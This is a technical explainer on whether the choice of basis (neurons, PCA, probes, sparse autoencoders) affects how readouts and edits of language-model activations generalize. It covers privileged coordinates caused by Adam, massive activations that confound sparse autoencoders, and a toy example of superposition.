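# Does the basis chosen for reading and editing activations change generalization?

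## Bases, directions and what it means for a readout or an edit to generalize

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each of its layers computes a vector for each token, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation that researchers study most is the residual stream, a running vector to which successive layers add their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer applies a linear map to the stream to obtain an input, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. A later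 layer can get information that an early layer computed, such as that the text is in French, only from this sum.

Researchers read activations, for example to monitor whether a user wants help with a crime. They also edit activations to change what the model writes. To do this, they add a vector to the activation or delete part of it while the model runs, or they change the weights that produce it. Both reading and editing require a description of the activation, and you can describe the same vector in many ways. For example, you can specify an arrow on a sheet of paper by how far it extends horizontally and vertically, or by how far it extends along each of the two diagonals. The set of directions used in such a description is a basis. In mathematics, a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, but in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks,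 people also use the word for larger sets.

A readout or an edit that works on the data its makers used may fail on other data. Telling whether the basis has anything to do with such failures takes both algebra and experiments. The algebra comes first because it rules out many of the answers one might expect.

### Where the directions come from

| Basis | Its directions | Data and labels it needs | Geometry |
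|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The model's own coordinates, one per dimension | None | Complete, orthogonal |
| Principal components (PCA) | Directions of greatest remaining variance in a sample of activations | Activations, no labels | Complete and orthogonal with every component kept; lossy after truncation |
| Probe | Weight vectors of linear classifiers | Activations with a label for each concept | One direction per concept, usually oblique to one another; incomplete |
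| Sparse dictionary | Columns of a learned matrix | Very many activations, no labels | Overcomplete, oblique; usually lossy |
| Random | Directions drawn by chance | None | Complete and orthogonal for a random rotation; overcomplete for a random dictionary |

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses "neuron" broadly to mean any single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinear function precedes it, so the residual stream has neurons too. PCA finds the direction along which a sample of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on, so its output depends on the sample. A concept that hardly varies in that sample will fall in the low-variance components, which users commonly discard.

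A linear probe computes a score wᵀh + b from the activation h, with the weights w and offset b learned from labelled examples. A dense probe uses every coordinate of h, while a k-sparse probe uses at most k. Subtracting the mean activation on examples without the concept from the mean on examples with it gives another direction from the same labels, without optimization. This difference-in-means direction is often used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs.

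The "no labels" entries in the table slightly understate how much labelling these methods need. PCA and dictionaries supply coordinates without labels, but finding which coordinates carry a particular concept, in order to detect or change it, usually takes labels. *MIB* uses supervision to learn a mask over neurons, components or dictionary entries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranks dictionary entries by how far their average value differs between positive and negative training examples, keeps the top k, and trains a probe on those. Any misleading pattern in the labelled data can affect which coordinates are chosen, however clean the dictionary is.

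### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that compresses nothing in the ordinary sense: its middle layer is much wider than its input, and a penalty keeps most of that layer at zero. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use, the encoder and decoder are

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

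Here h has n entries and f(h) has M, with M much larger than n. Each of the M entries is a latent. It has an activation value, which is its entry in f(h), and a direction, which is its column in W_dec. The nonlinear function σ keeps the values at zero or above. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sparsity of f(h))

so that a few latents add up to something close to the original activation, with λ setting the exchange rate between closeness and fewness.

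The versions differ mostly in the second term. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) penalized the sum of the latents' absolute values (an L1 penalty) and used the decoder matrix, transposed, as the encoder. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and zero all but the K largest latents. The JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues) zero every latent below a learned threshold and penalize the number that remain (an L0 penalty). The network can lower an L1 penalty without changing its output by shrinking all its latent values and lengthening its decoder columns to match. Holding the columns at unit length, as *Gemma Scope* does, prevents this. So does multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its column, as *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes.

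These dictionaries are large. The main *Gemma Scope* release has more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each has between about 16,000 and a million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

An overcomplete dictionary differs from the other bases in two ways. First, it has more columns than dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of latents reproduce the same activation, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The latent values of an activation are therefore defined only relative to a rule for choosing among the combinations, which here is sparsity. Second, the reconstruction ĥ is inexact, and whatever the model stored in the error h − ĥ is missing from the latents. Lieberum and colleagues measure the effect of this error by replacing h with ĥ in the running model and recording how much worse its predictions become.

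### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

Let R be any invertible matrix and describe the activation by h′ = Rh instead of h. Take a dense probe w and replace it by w′ = R⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of R applied to w. Then

w′ᵀh′ = wᵀR⁻¹Rh = wᵀh.

The scores are identical on every input, and the offset b carries over unchanged. So a dense linear probe available in one complete basis is available in all of them, and it behaves the same way on new data.

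The choice of basis also doesn't change the effect of adding a vector. An edit that replaces h with h + v replaces Rh with R(h + v) = Rh + Rv in the new coordinates. The steering vector has new entries, Rv, but the model receives the same activation. Likewise, adding a given vector has the same effect whether someone found it by looking at SAE latents or by another method.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, emphasize that the steering vector transforms by R and the probe by R⁻ᵀ. These matrices are the same under a rotation, which makes the distinction easy to miss, but they differ under a rescaling. For example, if a probe has weights (1, 1) and the first coordinate is then recorded in units a tenth the size, its values grow tenfold and the equivalent probe is (0.1, 1). Adding the new probe's weights to the activation as a steering vector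 adds (0.01, 1) in the old units, instead of (1, 1). The edit has changed substantially even though the readout is the same. The common practice of reusing a probe as a steering vector therefore assumes that the scale of the coordinates is meaningful.

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two directions are alike, depends on the same assumption. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted an invertible matrix into a small digit classifier and its inverse into the next layer. This left the predictions unchanged but shifted the cosine similarities between hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. Each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change overlapped by only 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

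Cain's manipulation changes the network itself, whereas a researcher who only writes activations in new coordinates leaves the network unchanged and can use any invertible R. Transformers allow fewer changes to the network, because their normalization steps depend on the length of the residual stream and stretching it would change the output. However, *ARO* (2026) explains that RMSNorm, a common type of normalization, commutes with rotations, so applying one rotation consistently to every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream preserves the model's function exactly. The architecture therefore doesn't favor any particular coordinates for the stream, but trained models do depart from this symmetry. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this departure to the Adam optimizer.

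### Where coordinates begin to matter

Even if every complete basis allows the same dense probes, training may pick different ones in different bases. Most training adds a penalty on large weights, such as the L2 penalty, which is the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖². A rotation preserves lengths, so the L2 penalty is the same in rotated coordinates and training arrives at the same probe. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves this for logistic regression, the standard method for training probes. Rescaling can change the probe, because a coordinate with small values needs a large weight, which increases the penalty. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before training is therefore a choice of basis. After PCA, this division means low-variance components need smaller weights, so the trained probe will rely on them more.

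The issue remains without the penalty. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that when a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, logistic regression moves toward the separator with the widest margin. The margin is a length, so it can change with the basis.

The results of other operations change even when the basis is only rotated. The L1 penalty is the sum of absolute weights, so the weight vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, and the same vector turned by 45 degrees has a penalty of √2. Training with this penalty therefore favours probes that rely on a few coordinates, and a k-sparse probe is limited to k coordinates by definition. Yao and colleagues state that a coordinatewise sparsity penalty is unchanged only by permutations of the coordinates and changes of sign. Ablation sets a coordinate to zero or to its mean, which removes a different part of the activation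 in each basis. An SAE's encoder sets most latents to zero and also loses the reconstruction error.

Ng shows that if a label depends on only a few of n coordinates, the number of training examples that L1-penalized logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of n. For any rotationally invariant method, there is some problem with a single relevant coordinate on which the number grows in proportion to n. In his simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input among as many as 1,000, the L1 method's error stayed very low while the L2 method's error approached the chance level of one half. This is the best theoretical reason to hope that a sparse dictionary will help. If "harmful request" were a single latent, a sparse probe could find it from a handful of examples. But the theorem requires the concept to lie along the coordinates already, and it assumes that the test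 data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't cover generalization to new distributions.

Most experiments comparing bases therefore vary several things at once. Kantamneni and colleagues train their ordinary probes with an L2 penalty on all coordinates, but train their SAE probes with an L1 penalty on k latents selected using the labels, after a lossy encoder. This is a reasonable way to test which method to use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the basis, because the penalty, the selection of latents and the information lost in encoding could also explain a difference in results.

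### A two-dimensional example

Consider a model whose activation has two neurons and carries two facts. One is a signal s, equal to +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is not. The other is a cue c, also +1 or −1, for something irrelevant such as whether the prompt ends in a bracket. The activation is

h = s(1, 1)/√2 + c(1, −1)/√2

so each fact lies along a diagonal and each neuron mixes the two: the first neuron holds (s + c)/√2 and the second (s − c)/√2. Suppose that in the training data every harmful request happens to end in a bracket and no harmless one does. Then c = s throughout. This is a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data and not in general. In the new data it runs the other way, c = −s.

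| Coordinate | Training data (c = s) | New data (c = −s) |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | √2 s | 0 |
| Second neuron | 0 | √2 s |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | s | s |
| Diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | s | −s |

The best single neuron is the first, which classifies the training data perfectly. It is always zero on the new data, so its accuracy there falls to chance. The dense probe does no better. Among all probes that fit the training data with a given score, the one with the smallest weights puts all its weight on the first neuron, because the second is always zero in the training data and weighting it would not improve the fit. The difference-in-means direction and the first principal component of the training data also point along the first neuron.

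If the diagonals are the basis instead, signal and cue are separate coordinates, as one would hope from a good dictionary. A minimum-norm dense probe gives them equal weight, so it is the same probe as before and fails in the same way. A 1-sparse probe can use either coordinate, but the two are equal on every training example, so no statistic of the training data can distinguish them. The probe is right on all the new data if it uses the signal and wrong on all of it if it uses the cue. Picking between them at random therefore gives an average accuracy of one half, no better than the neuron's. The new basis makes full accuracy possible, but picking the signal more reliably than chance requires knowing from another source that brackets have nothing to do with harm.

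That knowledge could come from a person who looks at what each coordinate responds to, or from a few examples in which signal and cue disagree. With it, the repair is to set the cue coordinate to zero in the training data, which leaves h = s(1, 1)/√2, and retrain the dense probe. Its weights then lie along (1, 1)/√2, so it reads s correctly on the new data, even with the cue still present there. In neuron coordinates, the same repair replaces both neurons with their average. Looking at neurons one at a time would not suggest this, because zeroing the first erases the training data and zeroing the second leaves it unchanged.

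More unlabelled data would not identify the diagonals in this example. When s and c vary independently, the variance is equal in all directions, so PCA cannot single out any of them. The four possible activations are (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Each has one nonzero neuron but two nonzero diagonal coordinates, so a sparsity penalty would favor the neuron axes, which mix s and c. Sparse dictionaries can separate concepts that are usually absent, a condition that the theory of superposition (more concepts than dimensions, stored along oblique directions) also assumes. In this example, both facts are always present.

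### Reading and editing

The direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, but the example hides this because its diagonals are at right angles. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between a probe that learns a boundary separating activations with the concept from those without it, and a probe that learns the vector along which an activation must move for the model to treat the concept as having the opposite value.

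The best direction for reading a signal can differ from the best direction for editing it. Suppose the signal lies along t = (1, 0) and a cue lies along the oblique direction f = (1, 1)/√2, so that an activation is h = st + cf, where s and c are the strengths of the signal and the cue. Reading along t gives s + c/√2, which depends on the cue. The readout w = (1, −1) gives s alone, since wᵀt = 1 and wᵀf = 0. But w is a poor steering vector. It equals 2t − √2f, so adding it raises s by 2 and also lowers c by √2, whereas adding t changes only s. Marks and Tegmark describe a similar case, in which logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction because the tilt reduces interference from a second feature. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and the difference-in-means directions had more influence on the model's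 outputs.

For reading, out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means that a readout built on one distribution of inputs still gives correct answers on another, with the meaning of the label held fixed. The new inputs might be prompts in another language, or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built monitors for harmful intent using some jailbreaks and tested them on others. A readout can miss harmful requests or raise false alarms, but these errors don't change the model's own behaviour unless someone acts on the score.

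An edit should produce the intended change on inputs unlike those used to build it, which is OOD generalization for editing, and it should change nothing else. A steering vector made from short statements should still work in a long conversation. Unlearning, the removal of some body of knowledge, should hold up when the question is reworded. A new fact inserted into a model should show in the answers to paraphrases. Any unintended change in behaviour is a side effect. An edit can do well on one of these requirements and very badly on the other. For example, destroying the model's ability to write would remove dangerous knowledge for all inputs, but it would also remove every useful answer.

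Whether an edit adds the intended concept and whether it damages the text need separate measurements. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, has a language model rate from 0 to 2 how well a text incorporates the intended concept. The model is instructed to disregard grammar and logical coherence, so this rating doesn't measure damage to either.

In theory, steering has no side effects if concepts are directions and concepts that do not interfere logically are orthogonal under a suitable inner product, because moving along one then leaves the others unchanged (*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, 2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that orthogonality is rarely perfect in practice, but that partial orthogonality is often enough for steering.

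An edit's side effects can also stay hidden until the inputs change. In the two-neuron model, the second neuron is zero on all the training data, so an engineer could ablate it, find every output unchanged, and conclude that the edit was harmless. On the new data, only the second neuron is nonzero, so the same edit removes the entire activation.

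## Why some coordinates in the residual stream are special

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far larger than all the others. These values distort PCA, SAEs and the scaling of steering vectors, for reasons that have little to do with any concept in the text. In theory, the stream has no special coordinates, because rotating it together with the weight matrices that read from or write to it leaves the model's function unchanged. If trained models followed the theory, a method that works on one coordinate at a time would do no better with the model's own coordinates than with a random rotation of them.

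### Where the architecture fixes the axes

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector as wide as the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the MLP activations, taken just after the nonlinear function, from the MLP output, which is added to the residual stream.

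The nonlinear function fixes the axes of the MLP activations, but the residual stream has no such step. For example, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, you get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the MLP activations before ReLU changes what the network computes.

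If a model's features were unrelated to the coordinates of the residual stream, each feature would spread over all of them. In a stream with d coordinates, a feature's component along each one would be about 1/√d of the feature's length, which is under 3% when d is 1,280.

### Testing for alignment

Tim Dettmers found residual stream coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other coordinate. In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of test text. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

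The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the entries x₁, …, x_d of one activation, with mean μ, it is

κ = mean((xᵢ − μ)⁴) / [mean((xᵢ − μ)²)]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. In a high-dimensional space, the entries of a random direction look, up to scale, like independent draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of such directions. A stream made of randomly oriented features should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A larger value means that the coordinates are privileged, and κ is close to d if a single entry holds nearly all of the vector's length. A value of 3 doesn't prove that the coordinates aren't privileged, because features aligned with them could also produce it if the features' values are normally distributed.

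The kurtosis of the trained model was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations. They then tested two possible causes:

- **Layer normalization.** Standard LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it depends on the basis. They trained a model with a version that subtracts nothing and has one scale for the whole vector. It predicted text equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.
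- **Finite precision.** Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might pay to keep large values in coordinates of their own. But rotating a trained model's weights by a random matrix hardly changed its loss.

Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation. When each read and write had its own rotation, only small tails remained. So the alignment arises during training because the layers work in the same coordinates, and a model doesn't need it in the stream.

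### Adam and OrthoAdam

That left Adam, the optimizer that trains most transformers, as the most likely cause. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, so it goes along (1, 1). Measured along the two diagonals instead, the same gradient is (2√2, √2). Adam again takes equal steps in both coordinates, but these now add up to a move along the first weight only. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in either coordinate system. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) sorts optimizers by whether they preserve a symmetry of this kind in factored matrix models. Gradient descent, momentum, Muon and Shampoo preserve it, while Adam and RMSProp do not.

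Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this suspicion by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers. They introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's averaging and division in the rotated basis, and rotates the step back. They also changed the softmax function in attention, which makes each head's weights over the tokens sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight goes to the first token, called an attention sink. Their "softmax-1" adds 1 to the denominator so that a head can attend to nothing. The results below are for models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

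| Optimizer | Softmax | Normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | One scale | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | One scale | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8× longer training) | softmax-1 | One scale | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8× longer training) | softmax-1 | One scale | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | One scale | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One scale | 323.0 | 27.3 |
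| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | RMSNorm, one scale per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The first five rows support the view that Adam causes outliers. SGD, which is gradient descent on small batches, has no per-coordinate division and leaves almost no outliers. The last three rows complicate this explanation, because OrthoAdam leaves huge outliers if the model keeps either the ordinary softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers persist under Adam without the per-coordinate scales, but those scales could still produce outliers in another way. Adam is therefore one sufficient cause of outliers, and features of the architecture are others.

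With all three changes, the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 352 to 3.0 on tokens after the first, and from 1,657 to 3.1 on the first token. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3. The effect of rounding numbers also depends on the coordinates. Storing the weights in 4 bits raised the standard model's perplexity by more than 3,500 and the modified model's by 0.2.

Training without privileged coordinates may make a model slightly worse. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) observed in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. When Kaul and colleagues switched from Adam to OrthoAdam while keeping softmax-1, perplexity rose by 0.1 to 0.2. But the OrthoAdam models predicted text almost as well with a kurtosis of 3, so they evidently store information without relying on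 outlier coordinates. Kaul and colleagues suggest that the outliers are an artefact of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, since they appear in the same coordinates whatever the text.

### One direction with most of the variance

The largest values, known as massive activations, occur at a few tokens, often the first, and help create attention sinks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect of these activations in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations, it stayed at 99.7%.

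PCA ranks this direction first (PC1), so anyone who keeps only the top components will keep it. To test its usefulness, Delisle and Tan trained dense probes on four text classification tasks (two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions). They compared probes trained on the whole activation, on the activation without PC1, and on PC1 alone. Separately, they replaced the PC1 coefficient with its mean while the model ran and measured the model's loss.

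| Model | PC1's share of variance | Probe accuracy: full activation | Without PC1 | PC1 alone | Model's loss: unedited | PC1 set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 3.93 | 4.73 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% | 3.15 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 2.60 | 4.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 |
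| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 86.4% | 86.6% | 39.8% | 2.76 | 3.09 |

With balanced classes, guessing would average about 35% on these tasks, so PC1 contains almost no information about the text's topic or tone. Yet fixing it at its overall mean raises the loss sharply, most of all in Qwen. When Delisle and Tan set PC1 to its mean at the same position in the text, the loss in GPT-2 and Llama returned almost to normal, so these two models depend mostly on PC1 having its usual value for the position. The probes' test data came from the same datasets as their training data, so the table doesn't show how PC1 would affect a probe under a shift, such as a change in prompt length.

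Random directions pick up the same signal because nearly all of them overlap somewhat with PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 alone explained 32% of the variance in surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the next token is. The 95th percentile for random directions was also 32%, but it was under 1% for random directions at right angles to PC1. A random baseline that performs well may therefore be measuring only the massive activations.

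Scaling steering vectors by activation length has a similar problem. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 coefficient and the length of the activation had a correlation above 0.999. Suppose 1% of tokens have activations of length 3,000 and the rest have length 100. The root-mean-square length is then 316, so a steering vector set to half of that has length 158, more than one and a half times the length of a typical activation.

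### How massive activations mislead SAEs

An SAE learns to minimize squared error, so it has a strong incentive to get PC1 right. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total variance is

total = w₁ · (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w₁) · (unexplained elsewhere)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, where the information used by the probes was located.

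The choice of latents suffers as well. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. The explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and u any direction at right angles to it. A signal of size a along v is the sum of two latents with directions

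d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

each with the value a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, whatever u and θ are. TopK SAEs limit the number of active latents and put no price on their size, so training has no reason to prefer a single latent along v. Zeroing one of the pair leaves an error of (a/2)·tan θ along u, which can be enormous. The latent looks important because its removal breaks a cancellation. An L1 penalty on the latents' values favours the single latent, since the pair costs a/cos θ in total instead of a. Adding one to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the proportion of top-50 latents that recurred in other runs from 6% to 95%, with less than 1% change in sparsity or reconstruction.

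Delisle and Tan's other remedy is to subtract PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top latents then recurred. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models, so the main improvement is in which latents rank highest.

This matters for editing. To switch the verb a model prefers between "is" and "are", Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. They tested the edits on sentence templates and words they had not used to choose the latents. With the ordinary ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When they kept the same dictionaries but excluded latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, success rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. With bypass, it was 7%, 38% and 2%. In Gemma-2-2B, where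 PC1 is less dominant, all three methods succeeded about 64% of the time. The edits failed because of how the latents were selected, and fixing this did not require a new basis. Bypass made little difference to reading. Probes on 20 latents chosen by their relation to the labels differed by less than one percentage point on average between ordinary and bypass SAEs.

Leaving extreme tokens out of the training data creates its own distribution shift. A GPT-2 SAE that Delisle and Tan trained without them reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as the standard SAE. On all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, and inserting its reconstructions into the model raised the loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Anyone using such an SAE has to avoid applying it to extreme tokens at test time too.

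### MLP neurons as units for circuits

Researchers agree that the coordinates inside the MLP (its neurons) are privileged, but most had given up on them as units of explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives the usual reason, that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* adds that interpretable features tend to combine very many neurons, which makes circuits intractably large. A circuit here is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on some task.

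Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. They looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". They used 300 pairs to score how much each unit contributed to the preference for the correct verb, and kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then set all other units to their mean activation on 40 held-out pairs and checked whether the preference remained. They also set only the circuit's units to their mean activation, to check that the preference disappeared.

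Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the usual baseline. Some of the remaining gap between MLP activations and SAE latents came from the scoring method. The standard method, Integrated Gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. RelP instead computes the scores by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and the advantage of SAE latents disappeared. The neurons also leave no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include that error as an extra unit.

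The hundredfold difference is the best evidence here that a privileged basis helps a method that selects coordinates. The MLP output is a linear function of the MLP activations, but the second matrix mixes the neurons together, so a method that picks coordinates one by one can no longer separate them. However, the held-out pairs follow the same templates as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same 200 neurons would control agreement in ordinary prose. The small size of the circuit also doesn't show that each neuron represents a single concept, since each may have other functions besides agreement.

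### What special statistics predict

If a model has a privileged basis, ablation, sparse probes and L1 penalties will generally give different results in the model's own coordinates than after a random rotation, but those results won't necessarily be better or hold on new data. Kurtosis doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish a coordinate that follows one concept from one that follows a position in the text or a mixture of several concepts, as both neurons did in the earlier example. Evidence on whether single neurons represent single ideas has long been mixed, though *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent ideas this way.

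Training can strengthen that tendency. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found often contained neurons and residual stream coordinates that matched natural concepts. Models with sparser weights were less capable.

Directions can also be special for what they do, wherever they lie relative to the coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, work by Anthropic researchers from June 2026, uses "privileged" in this sense. For layer ℓ, the method computes the average effect of a small change in the stream on the final layer at the same and later tokens,

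J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

over a thousand prompts, and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for each possible next token. The result is one direction per token of the vocabulary, for a concept that the model is disposed to put into words. There are more of these directions than dimensions, so the method describes an activation by a sparse combination of them, much as an SAE does. With this part of the stream suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. Rotating the stream and the weights together would rotate these directions too and leave their effects intact. Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a direction does in general from its use in one context, which is closer to the question of generalization than any statistic of the coordinates.

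## A synthetic test: recognising new combinations of superposed concepts

If a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, some of the concepts' directions must overlap. A linear readout can then be perfect on familiar combinations of concepts but badly wrong on new ones. A nonlinear readout that represents each activation as a combination of a few concepts can in principle be right on both. This is a second theoretical argument for reading activations through a sparse dictionary, in addition to the argument that it may require fewer labelled examples. Linear probes are equivalent in all complete bases, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for sparse dictionaries, because finding a sparse code is not a linear change of coordinates.

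### Interference

Let z list the strengths of m concepts in a text, most of them zero, and let W be a matrix with one column per concept. The activation is

y = Wz,

the sum of the active concepts' columns, each multiplied by its strength. In superposition, y has fewer dimensions than z has entries.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks store more features than they have dimensions when doing so lowers the loss. The networks compressed a list of features x to a shorter vector Wx and rebuilt it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were usually zero, it stored more of them, at oblique angles. Sparse features seldom interfere because they are seldom active together, and the ReLU removes negative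 interference. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowered the loss.

For a small example, put three concepts in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

| Active concepts (strength 1) | Activation | Reading along w₁ | Along w₂ | Along w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
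| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each concept lowers the readings of the other two by half its strength. Editing an activation to add a concept has the same effect. Adding w₁ to an activation that contains only concept 2 gives the correct activation for the pair. But adding w₁ when concepts 2 and 3 are both present gives zero, the same activation as for a text with no concepts at all.

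A better linear readout doesn't help. The three directions add up to zero, so any linear readout's scores on them also add up to zero and can't be 1, 0 and 0. A nonlinear rule works if at most two concepts are active and none has a negative strength. It subtracts the smallest of the three readings from each reading, then multiplies the results by 2/3. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active, this turns (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0).

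In this example, the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Each concept's strength zᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is whether z₁ exceeds one half. Each activation can be written as c·w₁ + b·w₂. For the first pair c = z₁, and for the second c = −z₃, so a linear probe that predicts a positive label when c exceeds one half makes no mistakes in training. When concepts 1 and 3 appear together, c = z₁ − z₃, and the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases because concept 3 lowers c. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy of such a probe for other angles. By their formula, the probe would miss half of the positive cases if w₁ were twice as long.

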